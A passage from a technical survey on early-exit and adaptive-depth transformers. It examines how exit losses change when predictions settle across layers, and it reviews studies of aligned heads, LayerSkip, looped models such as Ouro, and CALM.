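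When accuracy is lower, a smooth rise can also hide many reversals. If accuracy goes from 80 to 81 per cent between two layers, the second layer may have corrected the prediction for one picture in a hundred and introduced no errors, or corrected six and introduced five. The steadily rising curves in the aligned models are consistent with either case.

Jiang and colleagues trained ordinary models with 6, 9 and 12 layers, and in all three, accuracy kept rising until the last layer. When they cut the aligned 12-layer model down to 6 or 9 layers, the shortened models were slightly more accurate than ordinary models of the same size.

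The 12-layer model didn't need 12 layers to reach the accuracy of a 6-layer one. Ordinary training didn't reward making the answer readable in earlier layers, so late settling in an ordinary model is poor evidence that a task needs many layers. But CIFAR-10 is an easy task, and on ImageNet the aligned model also needed more of its layers.

These measurements don't show whether the ordinary 12-layer model had the answer at layer 7 in a form its head couldn't decode. One transfer experiment comes close to testing this. The researchers froze models trained on ImageNet and fitted a new linear classifier for CIFAR-10, and the aligned model's intermediate layers again performed better. If they fitted a separate classifier to each layer, this would suggest that the aligned model's layers contained more usable information, not just that the original head could decode them better. But the paper's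 description is also consistent with a single classifier applied to every layer, which would be much weaker evidence.

### Stopping early on ImageNet

Jiang and colleagues then stopped inference in the ImageNet models at the first layer whose top probability passed a threshold. The ordinary model ran to its last layer for most images, whereas the aligned model stopped early for most of them. For comparison, they trained a third model with a separate head at each exit.

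| Training | Accuracy | Speed-up | Average exit layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.28% | — | — |
| Aligned, shared head | 77.96% | 1.36× | 8.8 |
| Private heads | 78.32% | 1.42× | 8.5 |

The last column can be calculated from the speed-up, if the speed-up is 12 layers divided by the average number used. Most pictures exit early, but the average is still nearly nine layers, so a large minority must have gone through all or almost all of the layers.

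The aligned model's 2.3-point drop in accuracy may have come from some pictures exiting before the model had the right answer, from the exit losses making the last layer less accurate, or from both. Separating these causes requires the aligned model's accuracy on the same test when every picture runs through all 12 layers.

Comparing exit layers also overstates the difference in settling. An ordinary model might rank the right class first at layer 8 but give it a probability too low to pass the exit threshold. Training with an exit loss directly raises that probability, so more images would exit at layer 8 even if no predictions settled sooner.

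The model with private heads was slightly better on both measures, though the extra heads make it larger. The two exit-trained image models had similar accuracy at each layer, but the states in the private-head model resembled the final state less. An early exit with its own head can evidently be accurate even if its state doesn't resemble the final one.

### A straight path to the answer

Jiang and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason for predictions to settle. Their two theorems describe ordinary training, and both depend on strong assumptions.

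The first assumption concerns the path of the states. Picture the states of all inputs after one layer as a cloud of points. The Wasserstein distance between two clouds measures the least effort needed to move the points of one onto the other, and a geodesic is the shortest path between them. The paper cites a proof that residual networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, tend towards such a path. It then assumes that a fully trained transformer follows one exactly. Each state would move in a straight line at constant speed:

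$$x_l = \left(1-\tfrac{l}{L}\right)x_0 + \tfrac{l}{L}\,x_L$$

As a point moves along this line, its angle to the end point shrinks. So the cosine similarity between each state and the final state rises at every layer, which is the first theorem.

The second theorem adds neural collapse, a pattern that researchers have found in classifiers trained until they make almost no mistakes on their training examples. The last states of all examples in a class become nearly identical, and the averages of the classes move as far apart as possible. Each row of the output matrix also lines up with the average of its class. If there are $K$ classes, the rows $w_i$ then form a regular simplex, in which every row has length 1 and every pair satisfies

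$$w_i \cdot w_j = -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

The proof further assumes that neighbouring states have the same length, and that each layer moves the state only along the row of the correct class, apart from directions the head ignores. Suppose a layer raises the correct class's score by $\delta$. Every other score then falls by $\delta/(K-1)$, and the probability of the correct class changes as follows:

$$\frac{1}{1+r} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{1}{1+r\,e^{-\delta K/(K-1)}}$$

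Here $r$ is the total probability of the other classes divided by the probability of the correct class, before the layer runs. With ten classes, $\delta = 1$ and a starting probability of 0.5 for the correct class, the layer raises that probability to 0.75.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that a correct prediction stays correct in all later layers. This follows from their assumption that the probabilities of all other candidates fall by the same amount. Without that assumption, the correct candidate's probability could rise and still be overtaken by one that rises faster. The theorem doesn't specify the layer at which a prediction should settle.

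Neural collapse turns out to be unnecessary for this conclusion. If the states move in a straight line, so do the scores, apart from a scale factor that doesn't affect their order. Let $m_l$ be the final answer's lead over some rival at layer $l$. Then

$$m_l = \left(1-\tfrac{l}{L}\right)m_0 + \tfrac{l}{L}\,m_L$$

and $m_L$ is positive, since the final answer wins at the end. If the lead is already positive at layer 12, it must lie between two positive numbers at every layer after that. The final answer could never reach first place and lose it again.

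A single reversal shows that a state did not follow a straight path, so the theorems don't cover predictions like the "range" that Llama 1 7B dropped and later restored.

### Whether the assumptions fit next-word prediction

A regular simplex with $K$ corners needs $K-1$ dimensions. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary and only 768 entries in its state, so its output matrix can't have this shape. The output matrix of DeiT-S on ImageNet can't either, because there are 1,000 classes and only 384 entries. Of the datasets on which Jiang and colleagues trained DeiT-S, only CIFAR-10 has few enough classes for an exact regular simplex.

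Collapsing its states would also hurt a language model's predictions. "The capital of France is" and "Last spring she flew to" can both continue with "Paris", but the other reasonable continuations are very different. If every state before "Paris" were identical, the model would have to predict the same alternatives in both cases. Collapse does less harm in image classification, where each picture has one right label and the order of the wrong ones hardly matters.

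The proof also implies that the competing words always keep the same order, because their scores all fall equally. This contradicts what Lioubashevski and colleagues found in GPT2-XL, where the second- and third-ranked words usually settled after the top-ranked one.

The straight path approximates some models better than others. If the first and last states have equal length and are perpendicular, the state halfway through the network should have a cosine similarity of 0.71 to the last state. If the last state is longer, the similarity should rise sooner. In tests by Wei and colleagues, however, the token scores of Llama-3-8B stayed unlike the final ones through most of the layers and then changed quickly. A straight path could produce this pattern only if the first state were much longer than the last. Jiang and colleagues say that real networks may follow a geodesic only roughly, so the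 similarity need not rise steadily for every input.

Aligned training might bring a model closer to these assumptions, because it pushes every layer's state towards the same rows of the output matrix. In the image models, it grouped the states of each class more tightly at the intermediate layers. If the scores also take a straighter path, reversals should become rarer. Counting reversals in the models that Jiang and colleagues already trained would be enough to test this.

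### Scores for models tuned to stop early

*The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* includes three models prepared for early exit among its adaptability scores, which combine similarity to the final output with the share of layers skipped:

| Model | Score | Base model | Base score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerSkip Llama 3 8B | 0.54 | Llama 3 8B | 0.46 |
| SpecEE | 0.52 | Llama 2 7B | 0.52 |
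| EE-LLM 7B | 0.56 | None listed | — |

LayerSkip's gain of 0.08 is larger than it looks, because the scale worked out earlier for a 32-layer model runs only from 0.47 for unrelated scores to 0.67 for perfect agreement. On that scale, average similarity is near zero for the original Llama 3 and about 0.3 for the LayerSkip version. The intermediate scores became clearly more like the final ones, but most of the possible similarity was still missing.

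SpecEE, a method for deciding when to stop, has the same score as its base model, Llama 2. We would expect this if SpecEE leaves the model's layers unchanged, because the score is computed from the layers. Better stopping decisions could still save time.

EE-LLM 7B has no matched model in the comparison. It scores 0.04 higher than Llama 2 7B, but the released model's full name ends in "150B", which suggests that it was trained on only about 150 billion tokens. The difference could come from the exits or from much shorter training than Llama 2's, since the layers become less similar during pretraining.

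These scores agree with the direction of the GPT-2 results, but they can't show at which layer predictions settle, because two layers with similar scores can still have different top words.

### Models that repeat the same layers

Looped language models, such as Bae's recursive Gemma, can make a prediction after every pass through their repeated block, so developers can add a loss to each prediction.

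Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, did this for Ouro, a family of models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. A small trained part of the network, the exit gate, gives each pass $t$ a probability $p_t$ of being the place to stop. These probabilities also weight the losses:

$$\mathcal L = \sum_t p_t\,\ell_t - \beta H(p)$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the ordinary loss after pass $t$, and $H(p)$ measures how evenly the gate spreads its probability across passes. Without the second term, all the weight can end up on the last pass. Zhu and colleagues explain that later passes usually have lower losses, so the gate gives them more weight. They then receive more training, which lowers their losses further.

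Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, saw the opposite failure early in training. Their gate chose the first pass almost every time, and the later passes stopped learning. A gradual increase in the learning rate and a larger $\beta$ prevented this in their main model, which runs a block of 24 layers four times. Some of its scores after each pass, with an ordinary 24-layer model trained on the same data for comparison, were:

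| Test | Ordinary | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 69.1 | 60.7 | 76.5 | 81.6 | 83.3 |
| MATH | 54.1 | 44.2 | 60.9 | 63.6 | 63.8 |
| MMLU | 46.5 | 40.8 | 52.6 | 55.9 | 56.8 |
| CRUXEval-O | 6.2 | 6.0 | 18.2 | 17.4 | 16.6 |

Most of the improvement comes in the second pass, and the scores then level off. The score on CRUXEval-O, a test of predicting a program's output, falls slightly after pass 2, though by little more than its margin of error. In a separate run with eight passes, each pass after the fourth changed the loss by about 0.01 or less. On average, predictions in a model trained with an exit loss at every pass approach their final quality gradually.

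A single early pass scores 23 points lower than four passes on GSM8K, yet it predicts most of the same tokens as the full model. When Marchenko and colleagues drafted four tokens at a time from a single pass, the full model accepted 3.1 of them on average. If each token had the same independent chance of agreeing, that chance would be about 90 per cent.

In *Learning from Recurrence*, Chen, Elsdon and Goksen (2026) measured the stability of the top word more directly. They converted the 16-layer OLMo-2-1B into a model that repeats its middle four layers. At each training step, they chose the number of passes at random and applied the loss only after the last pass, so steps with few passes trained early predictions.

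The converted model then solved 7,473 school mathematics problems with four passes per token, and the researchers read its prediction after each pass. At 95.6 per cent of the 715,596 positions, the top word was the same after all four passes. The later passes mostly raised its probability. They also reordered the words below it, but 93 per cent of the reordering among ranks 2 to 10 had happened by the second pass.

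Most predictions in this model had settled by the first reading. But each reading included the seven layers before the loop and the five after it, so even a single pass through the loop used 16 layers, as many as the original model had. The result is therefore weak evidence of what an exit after layer 4 or 8 would predict.

The remaining 4.4 per cent of positions are about four tokens per solution. Yet accuracy on GSM8K's test problems was 40.9 per cent with one pass and 56.2 per cent with four. These scores come from separate runs where the model continued its own text, so small differences could build up.

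Chen, Elsdon and Goksen next trained the repeated block to reproduce, with a single pass, solutions that the model had written with four. One-pass accuracy rose to 48.5 per cent and four-pass accuracy to 62.7 per cent, so the advantage of the extra passes fell only from 15.3 to 14.2 points. Every pass uses the same weights, so training the first to imitate the fourth also improved the fourth. An ordinary stack has separate weights for each layer and might behave differently.

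Predictions in looped models may also settle for a reason unrelated to exit losses. Applying the same block repeatedly can bring the state to a fixed point, where another pass no longer changes it. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) measured how many passes it took for each token's state in Huginn, a looped model, to change by less than 2 per cent per pass. The number varied between tokens and was only weakly related to their position in the text (rank correlation 0.14). A token's top predicted word can settle long before its state stops changing, so this test doesn't show when predictions settle.

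### Spread, reversals and late tokens

The shift in the average settling layer is the best-supported result, based on the matched DeiT and GPT-2 models. The size of the shift in large language models is unknown. The agreement between LayerSkip's early-exit drafts and the full model's predictions suggests that it is large, but agreement at one exit doesn't show whether the prediction changed in later layers and then changed back.

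The layer at which a prediction settles also still varies between inputs. The aligned model classified some ImageNet images at an early exit but needed almost all its layers for others. In LayerSkip's news summaries, the layer 8 drafts disagreed with the full model on about one token in ten, so those tokens must have settled after layer 8. Exit losses could have narrowed or widened this variation. It would widen, for example, if easy tokens began to settle at layer 8 while hard ones still settled near layer 32. The published averages don't show which happened.

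At most 4.4 per cent of the looped OLMo-2's predictions changed between passes, so no more than that could have reversed, meaning changed and then returned. This limit doesn't apply to changes between the layers inside a pass, or to a model with an exit loss at every layer. The theorems can't show how often reversals happen in those cases, because they assume a kind of path on which reversals don't occur.

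Least is known about which tokens settle late. In ordinary Llama 2 translations, Shan and colleagues found that punctuation and words like "the" needed more layers than nouns. Nobody appears to have repeated this measurement on an exit-trained version of the same model. A simple way to do so would be to run both models on the same text, record the layer at which each token settles, and compare the two rankings. If punctuation and words like "the" still settled last, the exit losses would mainly have made tokens settle earlier in the same order. If they settled before nouns, their lateness in the ordinary model would have been a result of ordinary training rather than a sign that they are hard to predict.

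## What else changes inside networks with several exits

An intermediate prediction can improve because the layers compute something new, or because they produce the same result in a form that the head can use. Measuring gradients, weights and intermediate states may help to tell these apart. Kubaty, Wójcik and colleagues made the broadest set of such measurements in *How to Train Your Multi-Exit Model?*. They gave each exit its own head and trained image networks and BERT in three ways: with a frozen backbone, jointly, and by the mixed method.

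### Accuracy on small and large budgets

A network with exits uses less computation if it stops at a lower level of confidence. Kubaty and colleagues report the accuracy that each network reaches when its average cost per input stays within a given percentage of the full backbone's cost:

| Network and data | Training | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, ImageNet | Frozen | 10.23 | 33.91 | 68.02 | 78.38 |
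| | Joint | 50.10 | 73.99 | 76.38 | 76.44 |
| | Mixed | 49.50 | 75.17 | 78.28 | 78.33 |
| ViT-T, CIFAR-100 | Frozen | 28.33 | 47.32 | 61.50 | 63.99 |
| | Joint | 40.87 | 60.48 | 66.22 | 66.49 |
| | Mixed | 41.65 | 64.07 | 70.09 | 70.25 |
| BERT, 20 Newsgroups | Frozen | 68.53 | 83.75 | 85.75 | 85.69 |
| | Joint | 84.24 | 84.41 | 84.41 | 84.41 |
| | Mixed | 84.99 | 85.25 | 85.25 | 85.25 |

ViT-S and ViT-T are image transformers, CIFAR-100 has small pictures in 100 classes, and 20 Newsgroups consists of online posts to sort by topic.

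The ImageNet model with a frozen backbone classifies about 10 per cent of pictures correctly with a quarter of the computation, while the models whose backbones were trained with exit losses classify about 50 per cent correctly. With the full computation, joint training lowers accuracy by two percentage points and mixed training lowers it by almost nothing. Exit losses can therefore reshape the backbone without much harm to the final prediction, at least if the backbone has already learned its task.

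On CIFAR-100, mixed training also does better at full budget, by six points. The exit losses may reduce overfitting on this much smaller dataset, but mixed training also gives the backbone a second round of training. In a test with another image network, frozen-backbone training took 523 passes through the data on average, and mixed training took 1,166. A second round of training without exits would show how much the extra training contributes.

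The advantage disappeared when Kubaty and colleagues started from an image transformer pretrained on ImageNet. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, its full-budget accuracy was 89.95 per cent with a frozen backbone, 88.23 with mixed training and 87.85 with joint training. This case is closer to that of LayerSkip's Llama models, which also lost some accuracy at the last layer.

The benefit at low budgets also has exceptions. On STS-B, where BERT rates how similar two sentences are, the mean squared error at a 25 per cent budget was 2.43 with mixed training, 2.37 with a frozen backbone and 1.70 with joint training.

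### A larger head on the frozen backbone

If a frozen backbone already holds the answer in a complicated form, a more powerful head should recover it. Kubaty and colleagues varied the size of the heads in a ViT-T model trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet:

| Training | Heads | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | One layer | 26.35 | 41.69 | 56.72 |
| Frozen | Two layers, 2,048 units | 33.96 | 45.98 | 56.72 |
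| Mixed | One layer | 44.03 | 57.91 | 60.28 |
| Mixed | Two layers, 2,048 units | 44.61 | 56.94 | 60.15 |

The larger heads close 43 per cent of the gap between the frozen and mixed models at the smallest budget and 26 per cent at the next one, so the smaller heads caused part of the early layers' apparent weakness. The remaining gap suggests that the exit losses also changed what the early layers compute, because an exit-trained backbone does better even with a smaller head.

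This is some of the most direct evidence on the question, but it doesn't measure one layer in isolation. Larger heads use part of the budget, so the network has room for fewer layers. The mixed model is also 3.6 points better at full budget, so some of its lead at 25 per cent may come from a better network overall. A head with still more layers might recover more.

### Which exit steers the backbone

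To see which exits most influence training, Kubaty and colleagues compared the gradient $g_i$ from each exit's loss with the total gradient:

$$GD_i = \frac{g_i \cdot g_{total}}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_{total}\|}$$

Kubaty and colleagues use the term "gradient dominance" for how closely the direction in which one exit pushes the weights matches that of all the losses together. A value near 1 means the directions are nearly the same. In a ResNet-50 trained on Tiny ImageNet, the middle exits had the highest values under joint training, while the last exit had the highest value under mixed training. The researchers conclude that joint training concentrates on the middle of the network, while mixed training continues to favour the final prediction.

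The name is slightly too strong, since an exit can have a high value without having a large gradient. Suppose three exits have gradients of equal length, pointing at 0, 45 and 90 degrees. Their sum points at 45 degrees, so the middle exit scores 1 and the others score 0.71. Middle exits might score highest in joint training simply because their gradients lie between those of the early and late exits.

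Changing the loss weights is a separate way to test whether mixed training already favours the late exits. When Kubaty and colleagues gave later exits more weight, full-budget accuracy rose by 1.06 points with joint training and by 0.25 with mixed training. The smaller gain with mixed training is consistent with this idea, but the results are averages over three runs, with standard deviations from 0.32 to 0.75 points, so the difference is only suggestive.

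In jointly trained ResNet-50 models, full-budget accuracy did not rise steadily with fewer exits, although removing exits should help if they harm the final prediction by competing for the backbone. Accuracy was 65.59 per cent with an exit at every block, 67.21 with one at every third block and 65.79 with one at every fifth. The model with the most exits did about as well as the frozen backbone, which reached 65.76.

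### Whether the solutions lie close together

The weights of a network define a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and we can picture the loss as the height of the ground at that point. Two trained networks lie in the same basin if the loss stays low on a path between them. Kubaty and colleagues tested the straight path

$$\Theta(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\Theta_A + \lambda\,\Pi^*\Theta_B$$

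where $\Theta_A$ and $\Theta_B$ are the two sets of weights and $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1. The permutation $\Pi^*$ reorders the units of the second network to match the first as closely as possible. Without it, two networks that compute exactly the same function could look far apart just because their units come in a different order.

A low-loss path connected the mixed and frozen-backbone models, while the jointly trained model lay in a different basin. This suggests that mixed training adapts the kind of solution found by training without exits, while joint training finds a different one. If the same holds for language models, the LayerSkip versions of Llama 2 may be much more similar to the original than a model trained with exits from the start would be.

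However, the result comes from ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. Kubaty and colleagues don't say whether the mixed and frozen-backbone models began their second phase from the same trained backbone. If they did, finding them in one basin would be unsurprising. Joint training starts from random weights, and even two ordinary networks with different random starts can end up in different basins. To attribute the separation to exit losses, we would need to know how often that happens.

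Besides distance, solutions can be compared by how the loss changes around them. Kubaty and colleagues plotted the loss in random directions around each model and found similar landscapes for mixed and joint training, but a different one for the frozen-backbone model. A mixed model may therefore stay near the ordinary solution but respond to small weight changes more like a jointly trained one.

### Rank and information in the intermediate states

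Kubaty and colleagues also measured the numerical rank of the states at each layer. They put the states for many inputs into a matrix, one row per input, and counted the independent directions the rows span. If the states of 1,000 pictures all lie in one plane through the origin, the rank is 2, however many entries each state has.

In an ordinary network, the rank was higher in early layers and lower in deep ones. When exits could change the backbone, it was higher across the layers, by a similar amount in mixed and joint training. Kubaty and colleagues interpret this as greater expressiveness, which the exits need to work well. But a matrix of random numbers has the highest possible rank and contains nothing useful, so a higher rank alone doesn't show that the layers hold better features. Kubaty and colleagues also don't name the network or dataset behind these figures.

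The rise in rank can be consistent with the results of Jiang and colleagues, whose aligned image models clustered the states of each class more tightly at intermediate layers. Perfect clustering would leave at most one direction per class, but rank counts weak directions the same as strong ones, so tight clusters can still have high rank. The exits also differ, because Jiang and colleagues used one shared head, which pulls every layer towards the same directions, while private heads can each use different ones.

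The last measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the state $Z$ at a layer reduces our uncertainty about the input $X$:

$$I(X;Z) = H(X) - H(X \mid Z)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Compared with an ordinary network, the exit-trained networks had higher estimated mutual information in the early layers and lower estimated mutual information in the last layers. The change was larger with joint training than with mixed training.

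If this is right, the early layers didn't throw away information about the input, unlike those in Wang and colleagues' separately trained modules.

But mutual information is very hard to estimate for states with hundreds of entries, and even its exact value can be unhelpful. If there are 50,000 equally likely pictures and no two produce exactly the same state, the state identifies the picture, and the mutual information is 15.6 bits at every layer. Any difference between layers then depends on how the estimate treats states that are close but not identical. Kubaty and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates don't always fall with depth, though in a plain stack the true value can never rise.

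Their explanation is also doubtful. They suggest that the early layers needn't compress easy pictures because those pictures leave through an early exit. During training, however, every picture passes through all the layers, and every exit loss scores it. A simpler possibility is that the late layers receive a nearly finished answer and can discard more of the other information.

### Features for other tasks

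Exit losses could make early layers less useful for other tasks. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) reports that ordinary image networks learn general features in their first layers and specialised ones near the end. An exit loss trains the network to produce a task-specific answer sooner, so specialised features might form in earlier layers.

The transfer test by Jiang and colleagues is evidence for the opposite, since the intermediate layers of their aligned ImageNet model did better on CIFAR-10 than those of an ordinary model. But both datasets consist of images of everyday objects, and in the 2014 study features transferred less well as tasks became less alike. A test on a less similar task, such as estimating depth in a scene, would be more informative.

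Exit-trained language models should be compared with the middle layers of ordinary models rather than the last. *Layer by Layer* (2025) tested ordinary models, including Pythia, Llama 3 and BERT, on 32 tasks such as classifying and clustering texts, and found that intermediate layers consistently beat the final one. The best place to read within a layer also varies. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) found that always reading language models at a normalisation step 60 per cent of the way up achieved 86 per cent of the improvement available from the best choice of layer and component. An exit-trained model could easily seem to have better features if researchers read the ordinary one in the wrong place.

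ElasticBERT is a version of BERT pretrained with an exit after every layer. *Towards Efficient NLP* (2021) fine-tuned its first few layers on new tasks and compared them with the same number of layers from ordinary pretrained models. This test is closer to practical use and checks whether exit losses make the lower layers a better starting point for fine-tuning. Because fine-tuning changes those layers, the comparison can't show how much useful information their states held beforehand.

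The target of the intermediate loss probably matters too. *DeepMIM* (2023) added intermediate losses to image transformers that learn by filling in hidden parts of pictures, so the lower layers had to reconstruct the picture rather than predict its class. This strengthened the features of the shallow layers, made the attention heads more diverse, and raised one model's accuracy on ImageNet from 83.6 to 84.2 per cent. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Masked Image Modeling* (2022) found that this diversity almost vanishes in the last three layers of image transformers trained on class labels. A reconstruction loss encourages layers to keep detail that a classifier could discard, so a classification exit may not have the same effects.

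### Interventions on exit-trained language models

To learn which components produce a prediction, researchers change one part of a network and see what happens to the rest, because measurements of states can't show this. Six searches of the preprint server arXiv for circuit, ablation or probing studies of LayerSkip-type models found only one causal test, a small control experiment in a paper about looped models. The searches didn't cover blogs or forums.

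Suitable methods exist. The layer-skipping test of Csordás and colleagues, for example, measures how much the contribution of each later layer $l$ changes:

$$\frac{\|(h_{l+1}-h_l)-(\bar h_{l+1}-\bar h_l)\|}{\|h_{l+1}-h_l\|}$$

The bars mark the states in the altered run. The tests take the largest value over positions and prompts because the model may need some layers only rarely. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) extended these tests to models that gain layers during training. Running them on a LayerSkip model could show whether the late layers still depend on one another, although both layer dropout and the exit loss would affect the result.

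Researchers have studied Ouro, a looped model that Zhu and colleagues trained with exit losses, in more detail. According to *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026), Ouro was pretrained on 7.7 trillion tokens, compared with 419 billion in LayerSkip's longest run.

In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) found that Ouro's attention heads keep their roles from one pass to the next. In the 1.4-billion-parameter version, the top-ranked word after the first pass was already the final one for most tokens, yet the hidden state settled for only 10 to 19 per cent of tokens. They ran six passes although Ouro was trained with four, which may explain some of the remaining change in the hidden state. In the larger version, the state settled for 93 to 96 per cent of tokens.

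Each pass through Ouro also resembles a full pass through an ordinary model in how widely each layer spreads its attention over earlier tokens. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) found that Ouro's pattern across one pass closely matched the pattern across the full depth of Llama models. The loss after each pass may explain this, if it forces the block to finish a prediction. However, Parcae, which trains with a random number of passes, also repeats the pattern of a matched model without loops, so exit losses may not be the cause.

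Mu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*, examined what the later passes add. They gave Ouro short lists of facts, such as who has which box and what colour each box contains, and asked for the colour in a person's box. After one pass, both versions correctly answered at least 95.5 per cent of questions about a single fact. When the question required combining two facts, they chose the right colour out of four only 58 and 65 per cent of the time. After three passes, they reached 94 and 99.5 per cent. Training with a loss on the first pass had evidently not made the model complete this whole computation in that pass.

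Mu and Wang then took the attention queries at the last position in the third pass and inserted them into the first pass at the matching layers and heads. Queries are the vectors that determine which earlier text a position draws information from. This corrected 90 and 97 per cent of the questions that the model had got wrong after one pass and right after three. Queries from another question corrected only 24 and 21 per cent, about what guessing would give. The first pass therefore already held the facts in a retrievable form, but usually lacked the right query.

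When the inserted queries came from a different list of facts, the model most often named the colour that the current list gave for the other list's box. This suggests that the queries mainly carried information about which box to look in, not which colour to answer. The effect was weaker on questions about real passages, with no benefit in the smaller model and a modest one in the larger. The smaller model's colour result covers only how it ranked four colours, because its first pass never generated a colour as its answer.

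Mu and Wang ran the control on LayerSkip's Llama 3 8B, inserting queries from 16 layers higher into all the layers below the exit at layer 16. This corrected only 1.7 percentage points more of the errors than inserting queries from another question (95 per cent interval −2.5 to 5.9). Llama's layers have different weights, unlike Ouro's passes, so a query from layer 20 may not fit layer 4. Mu and Wang didn't repeat the test on the original Llama 3 8B, so the result doesn't show what LayerSkip training changed.

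## What adaptive-depth results show about ordinary transformers

An adaptive-depth model uses fewer layers for some inputs or tokens than for others. When such a model writes most of a summary from its first two layers, training with exit losses may be the cause. The result therefore doesn't show that ordinary transformers, which are trained without these losses, need few layers for easy words.

CALM (Confident Adaptive Language Modeling) is a useful case to examine, because its savings are large and several later papers build on it.

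### How CALM's exits learned to answer

In *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022) started from T5, a pretrained encoder-decoder model. The encoder reads the input text, and the decoder then writes the output one token at a time while attending to the encoder's states. Their main version has eight encoder layers and eight decoder layers. They fine-tuned it separately to summarise news articles, translate English into French, and answer questions about a paragraph.

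During fine-tuning, "Confident Adaptive Language Modeling" (CALM) applied one shared output head after each of the eight decoder layers and added up the losses. It weighted each loss in proportion to its layer number, as Jiang and colleagues later did for aligned training, so the last layer's loss has 22 per cent of the total weight and the first layer's has 3 per cent. Each loss could change all the layers below its exit for up to 500,000 steps, so CALM is an exit-trained model.

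CALM also has a frozen stage, but it differs from frozen-backbone training. After fine-tuning, Schuster and colleagues froze the model and trained a small classifier to predict whether a layer's top word already matches the last layer's. This classifier helps decide when to stop computing, but it doesn't choose words.

"Confident Adaptive Language Modeling" reports that its weighted loss mostly preserved the full model's performance compared with regular training. That comparison concerns the final output, so it doesn't show what the second layer of a regularly trained T5 would have predicted.

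### Layers used per token

To estimate the largest possible saving, Schuster and colleagues used an oracle that stops each token at the first decoder layer whose top word matches the last layer's. When summarizing, the model then used an average of 1.53 of its eight decoder layers per token, and the summaries' score for overlap with reference texts fell only from 38.32 to 38.24.

CALM's most successful practical rule stops when the gap between the two highest probabilities exceeds a threshold. To choose the threshold, the researchers lowered it step by step on a sample of inputs. They stopped when a statistical test could no longer guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, that the average difference from the full model's text was within a limit $\delta$. The following table gives the average number of decoder layers per token:

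| Stopping rule | Summaries | Translation | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Gap between top two probabilities, $\delta = 0.25$ | 2.62 | 1.76 | 1.03 |
| Gap between top two probabilities, $\delta = 0.1$ | 5.73 | 3.35 | 1.65 |
| Similarity of successive states, $\delta = 0.1$ | 8.00 | 7.68 | 2.00 |

The same summarising model used from 1.5 to 8 layers per token, depending only on the stopping rule. When answering questions, the model used fewer layers than the oracle under the looser limit, because it could stop at a word that the last layer would have changed. The number of layers used therefore depends on the model, the stopping rule and the tolerance for errors, so it doesn't directly measure how many layers a token needs.

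These averages also exclude the eight encoder layers, all of which process the article before the decoder generates any text. Llama has no separate encoder, so the same layers process the input and generate the continuation. Using 1.5 of 8 decoder layers is therefore not equivalent to using 6 of Llama's 32 layers.

Even within T5, the result varied with model size. A version with 12 decoder layers failed completely at answering questions when it used only the first one or two layers. Schuster and colleagues suggest that this model begins to form its predictions only at the third layer.

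### What later papers took from CALM

CALM was partly motivated by the saturation that Geva and colleagues had found in GPT-2, an ordinary model. It describes some continuations as trivial enough to need less computation. Chen and colleagues likewise justify early exit by saying that simpler problems need less computation, and compare it to people reacting quickly without overthinking. In *Two-dimensional early exit optimisation of LLM inference*, Hůla, Adamczyk and colleagues (2026) say they share the intuition behind CALM that not every part of an input needs the same depth.

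This description makes difficulty a property of the token and leaves out how the model was trained. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that training mattered a great deal. *You Need Multiple Exiting* applied CALM's rule of relaxing the threshold as a text gets longer to an image-captioning model. The model's intermediate decoder states were not good enough after normal fine-tuning, so the team added an equal loss at every decoder layer.

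These losses raised the captions' score on CIDEr, a measure of similarity to human captions, from 117.9 to 137.0, and raised the estimated saving in computation from 25 to 40 per cent. They made little difference on a task with a single-word answer, where accuracy rose from 87.0 to 88.5 per cent. Tang and colleagues attribute the larger effect on captions to mistakes that accumulate over the course of a caption.

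### Four conclusions that need different evidence

The claim that transformers need few layers for easy tokens combines at least four conclusions:

| Conclusion | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Some transformer of this size can answer these tokens early | One trained model that does so |
| An ordinary model already holds the answer at that layer | Readings from an ordinary model, using a simple trained probe |
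| The ordinary model's later layers do nothing for those tokens | Removal of those layers, with effects measured at the same position and later ones |
| The same tokens are hard in both kinds of model | Settling layers for the same tokens in matched models |

CALM is good evidence that early answers are possible, since one working example is enough to show this. Its eight-layer decoder, fine-tuned for one task, can evidently choose most of its words within two layers. The other conclusions are about ordinary models, which are trained without exit losses and could behave differently even if CALM's results are correct. As the toy cases showed, an exit loss can make an existing answer readable or move its computation to an earlier layer.

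A comparison by Shan and colleagues shows how misleading an exit-trained model can be as a guide to an ordinary one. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 12-layer classifier, with and without exit losses to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When each layer was read through the output head, the ordinary version first matched its own final answer at layer 7.01 on average, and the version with exit losses did so at layer 2.75. Exit losses moved the first match earlier in 13 of the 14 combinations of model and task tested. As with BERT's early matches, chance could explain a number as low as 2.75. Still, using that number as an estimate for the ordinary model would place its first match more than four layers too early.

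Shan and colleagues conclude that exit training doesn't create the ability to exit early. These numbers are compatible with that conclusion if it means only that ordinary models often reach their final answer before the last layer. How many layers before the last they reach it depends heavily on training.

### Whether the later layers can be left out

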